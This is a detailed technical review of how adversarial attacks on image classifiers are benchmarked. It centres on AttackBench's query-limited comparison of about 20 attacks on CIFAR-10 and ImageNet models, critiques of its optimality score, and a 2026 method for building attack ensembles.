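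Spreading the change can increase the total needed, despite the high success rates. In the linear example, the smallest ℓ1 perturbation lowers the first value by 0.35. With a cap of 0.3, the attack must lower the first value by 0.3 and raise the second by 0.1, for a total of 0.4. An attack with a budget of 0.45 therefore succeeds with or without the cap, but one with a budget of 0.38 succeeds only without it. The uncapped attacks succeeded on about 90% or more of the CIFAR images, so the budget was probably larger than needed for many of them.

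ℓ1 Auto-PGD fooled the transformer ViT-B/16 on 63.5% of images without a cap but on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped baseline missed adversarial examples for at least 15% of the images. Shirian and colleagues attribute such reversals to the limited search. On a ResNet-50, using five runs instead of one reduced a similar gap from four percentage points to two.

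Results on adversarially trained networks were mixed. On a network trained against ℓ1, Auto-PGD met the 95% condition with a cap of 32/255, though it fooled the network on only 8.7% of images without a cap. On transformers trained against ℓ∞, Auto-PGD didn't meet the condition with any of the caps. This makes sense because these models were trained to resist small changes spread over many pixels, the kind a low cap forces an attack to use. SLIDE kept all its success on the ImageNet transformer with a cap of 4/255, but without a cap it had fooled the model on only 6.0% of images, compared with 20.8% for Auto-PGD.

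## From 2024: how AttackBench scores attacks

Results from separate papers can't be combined into one ranking, so Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare attacks under the same conditions. They complained that researchers tested on different models and reported different measures, some a success rate at one ε and others a median perturbation size. Researchers also used rewritten versions of older attacks that nobody had checked against the originals, and gave some attacks more computation than others.

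*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a short summary of the project, adds a legal reason for evaluating attacks. The European AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, and a fragile model could pass if it is tested with a weak attack.

### What earlier benchmarks could compare

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* had already compared 15 attacks on 16 models in 2019, using the same attack settings for every model. Only five of the 15 were white-box attacks. For each attack, it plotted accuracy against ε and against the number of iterations or queries. For fixed-budget attacks, the ε curves came from a binary search over ε. The curves showed which of two attacks was stronger on a particular model.

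However, the ranking of the attacks changed from model to model. The table shows the median ℓ∞ perturbation size for four attacks on three of the CIFAR-10 models.

| Attack | Adversarially trained with PGD | Trained for provable robustness | Ensemble of networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.039 | 0.017 | 0.037 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.030 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| Basic iterative method with momentum | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
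| DeepFool | 0.040 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

DeepFool was the weakest of the four on the adversarially trained model and the strongest on the one trained for provable robustness. The benchmark had no rule for combining such results into an overall ranking. It also covered only ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and measured computation in iterations for some attacks and queries for others.

Most other benchmarks ranked models without evaluating the attacks they used. *RoBIC* (2021) criticised the arbitrary budgets that many benchmarks used and scored each classifier by a "half-distortion", which doesn't require choosing ε. DeepSec, which Carlini had criticised for faulty implementations, did compare attacks, but it used a fixed perturbation budget and had no single measure for ranking them.

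### The five stages

AttackBench works as follows:

1. Choose a varied set of models.
2. Run every attack on every model under the same query limit, and record the smallest successful perturbation for each image.
3. For each image, take the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found. These distances form the attack frontier. Score each attack on each model by how close its robustness curve comes to the frontier's curve.
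4. Average each attack's scores over the models.
5. Rank the attacks by their average, separately for each dataset and norm.

Cinà and colleagues call the score on one model "local optimality" and the average "global optimality".

AttackBench tested the attacks on five CIFAR-10 models: an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10, two adversarially trained networks, one network trained for provable robustness, and one that uses k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that deliberately masks gradients. The four ImageNet models were an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained networks. The attacks ran on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and on 5,000 ImageNet images. They were untargeted, so they could cause any wrong label.

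The attacks came from six public libraries and from their inventors' own code. Counted separately for each norm, there were 102 implementations of about 20 attacks: 6 for ℓ0, 21 for ℓ1, 42 for ℓ2 and 33 for ℓ∞. On ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues ran only 35 of them, leaving out some that had done badly on CIFAR-10. That makes 650 combinations of implementation and model, but the paper reports 815 experiments. The other 165 are probably a second run of the 33 ℓ∞ implementations on the five CIFAR-10 models, since the paper also reports ℓ∞ results for attacks that processed one image at a time.

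AttackBench identifies each image by a hash, a short code computed from its contents. It matches results image by image because the frontier takes the smallest distance for each image, which nobody could work out from the finished curves. The hashes also let other researchers confirm that they are using the same images, without Cinà and colleagues redistributing the images and risking breaking a licence. Someone with a new attack can submit a file of its results, and AttackBench then updates the frontier and all the scores without rerunning the older attacks.

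### A counter around the model

Cinà and colleagues put a wrapper around the model rather than edit the attacks' code, because their edits could introduce errors. The wrapper counts every forward and backward pass separately for each image, so one image in a batch can reach the limit before another.

The limit is 2,000 queries. After that, the wrapper returns a correct prediction for every forward pass and a zero gradient for every backward pass, so the attack can continue without crashing but can't record any new successes.

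The wrapper also records the smallest successful perturbation the attack finds. Many implementations return the last point they reached, even if an earlier one was better. If an attack finds successful perturbations of size 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, in that order, and returns the last, AttackBench scores it on 0.6. This compares the search methods fairly, but it makes badly written code look better than it is, since someone using the same library without the wrapper will get 0.7.

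For an attack that takes one forward and one backward pass per step, 2,000 queries allow 1,000 steps, a common limit in earlier papers. Attacks that need many more passes per step complete far fewer steps. One implementation of the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) averaged 361 forward and 1,620 backward passes per image on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network under ℓ2. It used about two forward and nine backward passes per step, so it completed only about 180 steps. For the same number of steps, it would have used more than five times as many queries as decoupled direction and norm (DDN).

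Attacks don't have to use all their queries. The fast gradient sign method used about 60, even with several values of ε to try. The optimality score depends only on the size of the perturbations, so an attack doesn't score higher for finishing in 500 queries, although Cinà and colleagues describe their ranking as taking efficiency into account.

### Searching for the smallest budget

AttackBench runs a fixed-budget attack at several values of ε for each image, because such an attack doesn't look for the smallest perturbation. The search starts at 100 changed values for ℓ0, 10 for ℓ1, 1 for ℓ2 and 1/255 for ℓ∞. It doubles ε after a failure or halves it after a success until it has found one value that fails and one that works. It then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest ε that failed and the smallest that succeeded. The standard search uses ten runs in all.

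Suppose an ℓ∞ attack succeeds on an image whenever ε is at least 5.3/255. The search goes like this:

| Run | ε, in levels of 1/255 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails |
| 2 | 2 | fails |
| 3 | 4 | fails |
| 4 | 8 | succeeds |
| 5 | 6 | succeeds |
| 6 | 5 | fails |
| 7 | 5.5 | succeeds |
| 8 | 5.25 | fails |
| 9 | 5.375 | succeeds |
| 10 | 5.3125 | succeeds |

The answer, 5.3125, is within 0.3% of the smallest budget that works. The search is less precise when the starting value is far off. If the search starts at ε = 1 and an ℓ2 attack needs only ε = 0.1, the first five runs place the answer between 0.0625 and 0.125, and the remaining five narrow that range to a width of 0.002, or about 2% of the answer.

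All ten runs share the 2,000 queries, so projected gradient descent (PGD) gets about 100 steps per run, while a minimum-norm attack such as DDN can use 1,000 steps in one search. That length suits Auto-PGD, which AutoAttack also runs for 100 iterations at a time. An attack that needs longer runs would do worse here than if it used all 2,000 queries at a single ε.

The search also assumes that an attack that fails at one ε would fail at every smaller ε. This holds for a perfect attack, but the fast gradient sign method can step past the adversarial region. If it fails at an ℓ2 budget of 1 but would have succeeded at 0.3, the search moves up to 2 and never tries 0.3.

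### From a curve to a score

Let $\rho_a(\varepsilon)$ be the robust accuracy that attack a leaves at budget ε, and let $\rho_*(\varepsilon)$ be the robust accuracy on the attack frontier. Let ε₀ be the smallest budget at which the frontier's curve reaches zero, which is the distance of the hardest image. The area under the attack's curve up to that point is

$$A_a = \int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \rho_a(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

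A stronger attack has a smaller area. An image adds to the area only until ε reaches the perturbation size $d_a(x)$ that the attack found for it, so the area is also an average:

$$A_a = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \min\left(d_a(x),\, \varepsilon_0\right)$$

This area is the average perturbation size over all the test images, with failures and perturbations larger than ε₀ counted as ε₀. Images that the model misclassifies from the start count as zero. Unlike a median, the area changes when an attack fails on the harder half of the images.

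Areas from different models aren't comparable, because a more accurate or more robust model has a larger area under any attack. AttackBench therefore compares each curve with a box whose height is the clean accuracy ρ(0) and whose width is ε₀. An attack that finds nothing has a flat curve along the top of the box. The optimality score is the area between the top of the box and the attack's curve, divided by the same area for the frontier:

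$$\xi = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_*}$$

The score is 0 for an attack that finds nothing and 1 for one that matches the frontier.

Cinà and colleagues wrote ρ(ε₀) instead of ρ(0) in both the preprint and the 2025 AAAI version, although they describe the box as based on clean accuracy. The frontier's robust accuracy at ε₀ is zero, so that formula would reduce to $A_a/A_*$, which gives worse attacks higher scores. Scionis and colleagues print the formula with ρ(0) and call the score the Attack Optimality Index.

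In an example with four images that the model classifies correctly, the clean accuracy is 1. If the best known distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, then ε₀ = 4 and the area under the frontier is their average, 2.5. An attack that finds distances of 1, 2, 4 and 4 has an area of 2.75 under its curve, so its score is (4 − 2.75)/(4 − 2.5) = 0.83. The table compares this with two other cases.

| Best known distances | Attack's distances | ε₀ | Attack's area | Frontier's area | Score |
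|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 4, 4 | 4 | 2.75 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| 1, 2, 3, 10 | 1, 2, 4, 10 | 10 | 4.25 | 4 | 0.96 |
| 1, 2, 3, 10 | 1, 2, 3, failure | 10 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

### One hard image can raise the score

The attacks in the first two rows both find a distance of 4 instead of 3 for the third image. The score rises from 0.83 to 0.96 only because the fourth image is harder. In the third row, the attack fails completely on the hardest image and still gets a perfect score, because AttackBench counts the failure as ε₀, which is also the best known distance for that image.

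The effect persists with more images. Suppose that nearly all of 10,000 images have a best known distance of 1 and that an attack finds a distance of 2 for each. If the hardest image has a best known distance of 4, the attack scores about 0.67. If that distance is 20, the attack scores about 0.95, although its perturbations are still twice as large as the best known ones for nearly all the images.

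Cinà and colleagues say they intended the milder penalty on robust models, because those models are harder to attack. But ε₀ comes from one image and is weak evidence of how robust the model is on the others. An image may also have a large best known distance only because every attack in the pool did badly on it, which raises the scores of those same attacks. Taking ε₀ from the 99th percentile of the frontier's distances would make the score less sensitive to a single image.

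Some of the published scores also don't fit the formula. A version of Auto-PGD from TorchAttacks, one of the six libraries, made one forward pass and no backward pass in the main tests. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network under ℓ∞, it succeeded on 5.2% of images, presumably those the network already misclassified, so it should have scored close to zero. Cinà and colleagues gave it 66 out of 100. An implementation of the Brendel–Bethge attack succeeded on slightly more images, 7.7%, and scored 3.9. Cinà and colleagues must have scored some failures differently from the formula, so a middling score means little without the success rate.

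### The frontier depends on the pool

The frontier is the best result in the pool, and the true minimum may be smaller. If every attack misses the same small perturbation, one of them can score 1 even though the perturbation it found is much larger than the minimum.

All the attacks in AttackBench use gradients, so gradient masking could make them all fail. The risk is greatest on the k-Winners-Take-All network, since Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, beat every gradient-based attack in AutoAttack in Croce and Hein's tests of that defence. AttackBench's frontier for this network may therefore be well above the true minimum. Cinà and colleagues plan to add gradient-free attacks.

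An attack's score also depends on how many implementations are in the pool. For ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, the frontier combines the results of 42 implementations, which together could use up to 84,000 queries per image, while a single attack is limited to 2,000. For ℓ0 there are only six implementations, two of them versions of the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), so the frontier is easier for the best one to match. A score of 0.95 under ℓ0 is therefore weaker evidence of a good attack than the same score under ℓ2.

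Adding a new attack to the pool can change every older attack's score, usually lowering it, though it can also raise it. Suppose the best distances for three images are 1, 5 and 10, and an older attack finds 1 for the first and fails on the other two. Its score is 9/14, or 0.64. If a new attack then reduces the third image's best distance from 10 to 6, the older attack's score rises to 5/6, or 0.83, although its own results are the same.

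### Default settings and a fixed query limit

AttackBench runs each implementation with its default settings. This stops researchers from tuning their own attack more carefully than its rivals, and it shows what most users of a library would get. However, the rankings then depend on the default settings as well as the algorithms. The Brendel–Bethge attack, for example, ranked much lower in Pintor and colleagues' tests when it had to use the same settings for every image.

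The Carlini–Wagner attack is an exception to the rule of using default settings, because its usual search for the constant c needs far more than 2,000 queries. Cinà and colleagues shortened the search to fit that limit, which probably lowers the attack's score.

Scionis and colleagues object to giving every attack the same number of queries, because some attacks stop improving after 100 or 200. They also object to judging attacks one at a time, because an attack with a low score may be the only one that finds a small perturbation for certain images, which makes it useful in combination with others.

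### What the average leaves out

The average over models can hide a complete failure on one of them. These are the ℓ∞ scores, out of 100, of one implementation of FAB on the five CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.7 |
| Trained for provable robustness | 96.6 |
| Adversarially trained, first network | 98.4 |
| Adversarially trained, second network | 98.4 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 0.6 |

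The average is 78.3, the same as for an attack that scores 78.3 on every network. A tester with an ordinary or adversarially trained network could rely on FAB, but one who suspects gradient masking should not. The success rate doesn't show the problem either. FAB found an adversarial example for 99.9% of images on the k-Winners-Take-All network, but nearly all its perturbations were about ε₀ or larger.

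The average also depends on which models Cinà and colleagues included. If two of the five models masked gradients, rather than one, FAB's average would be below 60.

AttackBench also records running time but does not include it in its score. Attacks with similar query counts can take very different amounts of time. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under ℓ∞, an implementation of the Carlini–Wagner attack took 2,314 seconds at 1,979 queries per image, while FMN took 277 seconds at 1,998.

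The same attack can take much longer in one library than in another. On that network under ℓ2, two implementations of PGD used almost the same number of queries, but one took 274 seconds and the other 812. The faster one came from AdvLib, the only library that lets each image in a batch have its own ε. When Cinà and colleagues ran the attacks on one image at a time, the five best ℓ∞ attacks all took between 9 and 12 seconds, so much of the difference in running time probably comes from how the libraries handle batches.

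## What AttackBench found

AttackBench ran 102 implementations of about 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, then 35 of them on four ImageNet networks. The table shows the three best attacks for each norm, from the results Cinà and colleagues published in 2025. Each score is the attack's optimality score, averaged over the networks and multiplied by 100. Where several libraries offer the same attack, the score is for the best version.

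| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4, FMN 85.3, VFGA 80.2 | σ-zero 99.8, FMN 87.5, VFGA 71.2 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2, Auto-PGD 90.9, FMN 90.4 | Auto-PGD 98.0, PDPGD 97.3, targeted Auto-PGD 94.8 |
| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9, Auto-PGD 92.9, targeted Auto-PGD 92.2 | DDN 98.6, targeted Auto-PGD 98.1, basic iterative method 97.3 |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD 97.6, Auto-PGD 97.5, basic iterative method 94.6 | Targeted Auto-PGD 99.2, PDPGD 98.2, FMN 98.2 |

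FMN is the fast minimum-norm attack, DDN is decoupled direction and norm, and PDPGD is Matyasko and Chau's attack with a proximal step. VFGA adds random noise to selected inputs.

σ-zero is the only clear winner. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, the top five attacks are within 2.1 points of each other, and two versions of Auto-PGD differ by just as much. The original code scored 92.9 and the version in AdvLib, one of the six public libraries, scored 90.8.

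The ranking also depends on which networks are tested. DDN and Auto-PGD have the same average ℓ2 score to two decimal places, 92.88. Based on the scores Cinà and colleagues report for each network, DDN would lead by 95.3 to 92.9 without the k-Winners-Take-All network, which masks its gradients. Auto-PGD would lead by 95.8 to 93.9 without the network trained for provable robustness. That network counts for a fifth of the average, although its scores depend on only 39% of the test images because it misclassifies the other 61% before any attack.

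Auto-PGD did well for a fixed-budget attack, and with a search over ε it kept up with attacks designed to find the smallest perturbation. But the original code is slow. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under ℓ2, it took 709 seconds, compared with 278 for DDN. AdvLib's version took 277 seconds on the same network and scored only 0.3 points lower.

Cinà and colleagues conclude that researchers should test new defences with different attacks from the usual ones. This is good advice for anyone who still relies on a single-step attack or an unchecked library. It matters less for ℓ∞ tests with AutoAttack, which already includes the top-ranked attack, targeted Auto-PGD.

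### What a few queries can do

The fast gradient sign method scored 62.9 under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 with about 60 queries per image (40 forward and 20 backward passes), so the search probably tried 20 values of ε. The Carlini–Wagner ℓ∞ attack scored about the same, 62.5, with nearly 2,000 queries, although Cinà and colleagues had to shorten its search to fit the query limit.

The single-step attack did best on the network trained for provable robustness, where it scored 84.1 and beat FMN's 80.0. On the ordinary network it scored only 56.2, against 97.0 for FMN. It also did worse under other norms, averaging 37.9 under ℓ2 and 28 under ℓ1.

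The trust-region attack, a little-known method from 2018, did better with few queries. It adjusts the length of each step according to how well a linear approximation predicted the effect of the last one. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network under ℓ∞, it scored 84.9 with 24 queries. Its better version averaged 81.4 over the five networks with about 130 queries per image. The attack would suit a quick check during development, but its score of 64 on the k-Winners-Take-All network makes it a poor choice for a final test.

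VFGA was the fastest of the leading ℓ0 attacks because it stops early. It averaged 388 forward and 18 backward passes on CIFAR-10, where it succeeded on 94.4% of images. On ImageNet its success rate fell to 63.6%.

### The same attack in different libraries

Changing the library often affected the score more than changing the attack. The table compares the best and worst versions of five attacks on CIFAR-10. Some figures are averages of the scores for individual networks.

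| Attack and norm | Best version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, ℓ1 | Original code, 90.9 | ART, 25.6 |
| Basic iterative method, ℓ2 | Foolbox, 88.3 | ART, 22.6 |
| FMN, ℓ2 | AdvLib, 90.8 | Foolbox, 53.9 |
| PGD, ℓ2 | TorchAttacks, 83.0 | AdvLib, 54.7 |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | AdvLib, 81.8 | TorchAttacks, 64.8 |

Success rates don't reflect most of these gaps. ART's Auto-PGD found an adversarial example for 98.8% of images under ℓ1, but its perturbations were much larger than necessary. A robustness curve based on them would greatly overestimate the model's robustness at small perturbation budgets.

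Cinà and colleagues attribute ART's low score to restarts. ART runs Auto-PGD from five random starting points by default, while the original code and AdvLib use one. The extra runs use up the queries at one ε before the search reaches smaller values.

Restarts probably don't fully explain the low ℓ1 score. On the ordinary network, ART's Auto-PGD scored 12 under ℓ1 but 95.8 under ℓ2 and 93.2 under ℓ∞, even though five restarts should use up queries under all three norms. ART's code may lack the sparse steps and exact projection that Croce and Hein designed for ℓ1.

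AdvLib isn't always a safe choice either. On one adversarially trained network under ℓ2, its fast version of PGD scored 29.4 and TorchAttacks' slower version scored 94.9, although both succeeded on every image. Under ℓ∞, AdvLib's PGD was the best version of that attack, averaging 93.2, so a library's good result under one norm is weak evidence of how it will do under another.

An attack's original code can be weaker than a library's version of it. On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD scored 36.2 under ℓ2 and 39.1 under ℓ∞, while AdvLib's version scored 95.9 and 97.0. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original used cross-entropy and AdvLib used the difference-of-logits-ratio loss. But DDN also uses cross-entropy, and it came first on ImageNet under ℓ2 with 98.6. The basic iterative method uses it too and scored 98.0 under ℓ∞. The original Auto-PGD also beat AdvLib's version on CIFAR-10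 under both norms. Cross-entropy alone can't explain a gap of nearly 60 points, so the two versions probably also differ elsewhere in their code or settings.

DDN's first place under ℓ2 depends on a small change to the attack. AdvLib has two versions, one of them labelled DDN-NQ, presumably for "no quantisation", meaning it doesn't round images to 256 levels at each step. DDN-NQ averaged 92.9 on CIFAR-10. The other version averaged 88.5, which would have put DDN fifth. On one adversarially trained network, the scores were 98.0 and 82.4.

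Some versions also waste computation. An attack that follows the difference between two logits can subtract them first and compute the gradient in one backward pass. Cinà and colleagues found versions of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack that get the same result with two passes, one for each logit. With a fixed query limit, these versions complete fewer steps.

Cinà and colleagues report some of these scores inconsistently. Their table of leading attacks groups the original Auto-PGD with AdvLib's version on ImageNet under ℓ2, as if the two had similar results, but their text gives scores of 36.2 and 95.9. In their later summary, they attribute the ℓ1 score of 90.9 on CIFAR-10 to AdvLib, but the scores for individual networks show that it belongs to the original code and that AdvLib's version averaged about 81.

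### Crashes

Cinà and colleagues say they found five programming errors, but they describe only three:

- The original code for the Brendel–Bethge attack crashes unless it finds a misclassified starting point for every image in the batch.
- DeepFool in TorchAttacks crashes on a batch if one of the labels equals the number of classes, because the code looks for a class that doesn't exist.
- The ℓ0 version of FMN in Foolbox crashes during the projection step, also because of an index that is out of range.

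An implementation that runs normally but returns perturbations several times too large is more dangerous than one that crashes, because the user gets a plausible robustness figure instead of an obvious failure.

Problems with starting points probably explain why the Brendel–Bethge attack came last under ℓ∞, with an average score of 32. On the ordinary network under ℓ2, Foolbox's version made 634 forward passes per image and no backward passes, so it never computed a gradient. Its success rate was 5.4%, barely above the 5.2% of images that the network misclassifies without an attack. On an adversarially trained network where it got started, it succeeded on 92% of images under ℓ∞ and scored 90.7. Its low rank is therefore evidence against this implementation with default settings, not against the algorithm, which had been among the strongest in earlier comparisons.

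### An ordinary network and one that masks its gradients

Most attacks do well on an ordinary network. The table compares ℓ2 scores on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with those on the k-Winners-Take-All network. The success rate counts perturbations of any size.

| Attack | Score, ordinary network | Score, k-Winners-Take-All | Success rate, k-Winners-Take-All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD (AdvLib) | 96.8 | 95.8 | 100% |
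| Targeted Auto-PGD (original) | 98.9 | 93.9 | 100% |
| FMN (original) | 97.6 | 83.7 | 100% |
| DDN (Foolbox) | 98.0 | 83.2 | 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner (AdvLib) | 96.0 | 79.0 | 94.8% |
| ALMA (AdvLib) | 98.9 | 37.6 | 100% |
| FAB (AdvLib) | 96.9 | 1.2 | 98.2% |
| DeepFool (Foolbox) | 67.2 | 0.9 | 100% |

On the ordinary network, all of these attacks except DeepFool were within three points of each other. On the k-Winners-Take-All network, the gap between the best and the worst was 95 points. As under ℓ∞, FAB succeeded on almost every image on this network, but only with very large perturbations.

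FAB and DeepFool probably fail because they use the length of the gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary. k-Winners-Take-All breaks the loss into many small pieces, so the slope of one piece is a poor guide to that distance. If the local slope is much flatter than the average slope, the attack moves much too far. Auto-PGD and DDN use the gradient only for direction and set the length of each step separately, so a misleading slope affects them less.

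Auto-PGD's 95.8 may still overstate its strength here, since every attack behind the frontier uses gradients.

An attack with a low average can still be the strongest on some networks. ALMA tied for first on the ordinary network under ℓ2 and came first on one of the adversarially trained networks, with 98.4. But it scored 62.5 on the other adversarially trained network and 37.6 on k-Winners-Take-All, so it averaged 76.0 and missed the top five.

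### What the strongest attacks have in common

Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient or use a projection with a similar effect, so the size of the gradient doesn't determine the size of the step. None of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size. Most of them shorten their steps during the run, either on a schedule or when progress slows. Fewer of the leading attacks use momentum or the Adam optimiser.

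These are correlations, because Cinà and colleagues compared whole attacks, which also differ in their losses, starting points and default settings. To show that normalisation helps, they would have had to remove it from an attack and keep everything else the same. The features are also common in recent attacks, whose inventors often tuned them on similar networks with about 1,000 steps, so some of the advantage may come from that tuning.

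The fast gradient sign method and DeepFool both normalise the gradient but rank near the bottom, so normalisation alone isn't enough for a good score. The basic iterative method and PGD came third and fourth under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 while keeping the same step size throughout a run. A changing step size therefore isn't necessary for a good score, though it may be necessary to come first.

The Carlini–Wagner attack uses the raw gradient and no step-size schedule. Under ℓ2, AdvLib's version scored 96.0 on the ordinary network and 94.4 on one of the adversarially trained ones, but between 58 and 81 on the other three. Adam rescales each variable's steps, which has some of the effect of normalisation, so the attack isn't a clean counterexample.

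Separate experiments on individual attacks give better evidence of cause and effect. Removing normalisation from σ-zero doubled the median number of values the attack changed on one CIFAR-10 network, while Auto-PGD's step-size rule lowered robust accuracy by only one or two percentage points. Normalisation may therefore matter a lot for some attacks. An adaptive step size brings a smaller gain, but it saves the user from tuning the step size by hand.

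### Scores for attacks that did nothing

Some of the published scores can't be right. AttackBench's formula gives a score of zero to an attack that finds no adversarial examples. Yet Auto-PGD from TorchAttacks, which never computed a gradient in the main tests, averaged 63.0 under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, well above the 40.6 for Foolbox's DeepFool, which succeeded on 98.6% of images.

FAB provides a more direct comparison. On the k-Winners-Take-All network under ℓ2, the original code and TorchAttacks' version both averaged 85 forward and 453 backward passes, so they probably ran the same search. The two versions recorded very different results:

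| Version of FAB | Success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 93.6% | 1.4 |
| TorchAttacks | 34.6% | 50.0 |

The network misclassifies 34.5% of images without an attack, so TorchAttacks' version recorded almost no new successes. It may have discarded perturbations above some limit, while the original code kept them. Under the formula, a success at a very large distance counts the same as a failure, so both versions should have scored close to zero.

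The pattern of scores suggests a possible cause. An attack that finds nothing should have a flat robustness curve at the clean accuracy ρ. If the software instead drew a straight line from ρ down to zero at ε₀, the area under the curve would be half of the box, ρε₀/2. Writing f for the area under the frontier's curve as a fraction of the box, the score would be

$$\xi = \frac{\rho\varepsilon_0 - \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\varepsilon_0}{\rho\varepsilon_0 - f\rho\varepsilon_0} = \frac{1}{2(1-f)}$$

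This can't be less than 0.5, and all ten scores for TorchAttacks' Auto-PGD under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ are between 56 and 71. The score would also depend only on the network and the norm, so two attacks that find nothing on the same network should get the same score under the same norm. ART's version of the Brendel–Bethge attack also found nothing on three networks under ℓ∞, and its scores there (59.2, 56.4 and 63.2) match those of TorchAttacks' Auto-PGD. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because other errors could produce the same pattern.

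The problem with TorchAttacks' Auto-PGD seems to be how it handles batches. When Cinà and colleagues ran attacks on one image at a time, they listed the same implementation among the top ℓ∞ attacks, with a score of about 98.5.

The error probably has little effect on first place, because every leading attack in the table succeeded on at least 99.8% of images. Lower ranks are less reliable. For example, VFGA's score of 71.2 on ImageNet may be too high, because the attack failed on more than a third of the images.

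The table of the worst attacks contains another apparent mistake. It lists 38 as both the success rate and the score of the Brendel–Bethge attack under ℓ1. The scores for individual networks average about 24, so the score column probably repeats the success rate.

### Testing one's own attacks

Several of AttackBench's creators also developed attacks that it ranks. Jérôme Rony and Ismail Ben Ayed worked on DDN and ALMA and wrote AdvLib. Maura Pintor, Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli worked on FMN, and Pintor and Biggio also worked on σ-zero with Antonio Cinà. Their attacks came first under ℓ0 and ℓ2 on both datasets, although DDN only tied for first on CIFAR-10.

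The results don't look like simple favouritism. Attacks by other researchers came first under ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Under ℓ2, ALMA missed the top five on CIFAR-10, and AdvLib's version of PGD was among the worst attacks. The attacks ran with default settings, so none could be specially tuned during the benchmark.

Their choices could still have unintentionally favored their own attacks. The limit of 2,000 queries allows 1,000 ordinary steps, the number that the DDN, ALMA, FMN and σ-zero papers used in their main tests or longer runs. An attack designed for a few dozen steps gains nothing from the remaining queries, and one designed for 10,000 steps has to stop early.

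The choice of competing attacks matters most for σ-zero. The ℓ0 ranking leaves out Sparse-PGD, the gradient-free attack Sparse-RS, and the Brendel–Bethge attack, whose results in the σ-zero paper were much closer to σ-zero's than FMN's were. σ-zero might still have come first with them included, but its 13-point lead over FMN on CIFAR-10 probably overstates its advantage over the best alternative.

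An independent group could settle much of this by repeating the tests with other networks and query limits. *AttackBenchLib*, by Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues, makes that easier with a Python package that runs the attacks and computes the scores. The package adds SuperDeepFool, which wasn't in the 2025 rankings, and marks a few library versions as not yet working. Its list of implemented attacks doesn't include σ-zero, so anyone who wants to check the ℓ0 result has to add it first.

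Cinà and colleagues also promised to keep an online leaderboard updated as new attacks appear, so its order may differ from the 2025 rankings.

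## 2026: combining minimum-norm attacks and ranking models over all perturbation sizes

AttackBench scores attacks one at a time, but a tester can run several and keep the smallest perturbation found for each image. The table shows the perturbation sizes that two hypothetical attacks find on four images.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
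| Attack B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.75 |
| Smaller of the two | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.25 |

Attack B is better on average, but adding attack A still cuts the average by almost a fifth, because A does much better on the first image. If the pool contained only these two attacks, each would have an optimality score of 0.71 and the pair would score 1.

Adding an attack to a combination never worsens the result, so the only reason to leave one out is the queries it uses. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis and colleagues look for the combination that comes closest to the attack frontier with a limited number of queries. They then use these combinations to rank models without choosing a single perturbation size ε.

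### Choosing attacks by their gain per query

Scionis and colleagues ran every attack in their pool for up to 1,000 queries per image and recorded the best distance so far after every 10 queries. From these records they could work out the score of any combination without running the attacks again. Their algorithm builds an ensemble as follows:

1. Start with no queries for any attack.
2. List every way of raising one attack's allowance to a higher multiple of 100 queries, up to 1,000.
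3. For each option, divide the rise in the ensemble's optimality score, averaged over a set of training models, by the number of queries it adds.
4. Make the change with the highest ratio.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no affordable change improves the score.

Suppose attack A needs 400 queries to find the distances in the table and attack B needs 800. The algorithm adds A first, because A raises the score by 0.18 per 100 queries and B by only 0.09. Adding B next would raise the score by 0.29, or 0.04 per 100 queries. Suppose also that a restart of A takes 200 queries and reduces the second image's distance from 4 to 3. The restart raises the score by less than B does, 0.14, but by more per 100 queries, 0.07, so the algorithm adds it before B.

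Because the algorithm never removes queries it has assigned to an attack, an early choice can become redundant, but every larger ensemble contains the smaller ones. Scionis and colleagues saved the ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, so a tester who has run the smallest can extend it without starting again.

AutoAE builds its ensembles by a similar rule at a single ε. Liu and colleagues prove that, against the defence used to build it, AutoAE's ensemble reaches at least 63% of the best success rate possible with the same number of iterations. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an attack adds fewer new successes as the ensemble grows. The optimality score also has diminishing returns, but Scionis and colleagues describe their algorithm as a heuristic and don't prove a similar bound.

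### A minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD

The pool contains six existing minimum-norm attacks: σ-zero, the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), decoupled direction and norm (DDN), ALMA, and Matyasko and Chau's PDGD and PDPGD. Each ran only under the norms it supports. Each attack had an ordinary run and also ran towards the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. All but DDN and ALMA also ran from five random starting points.

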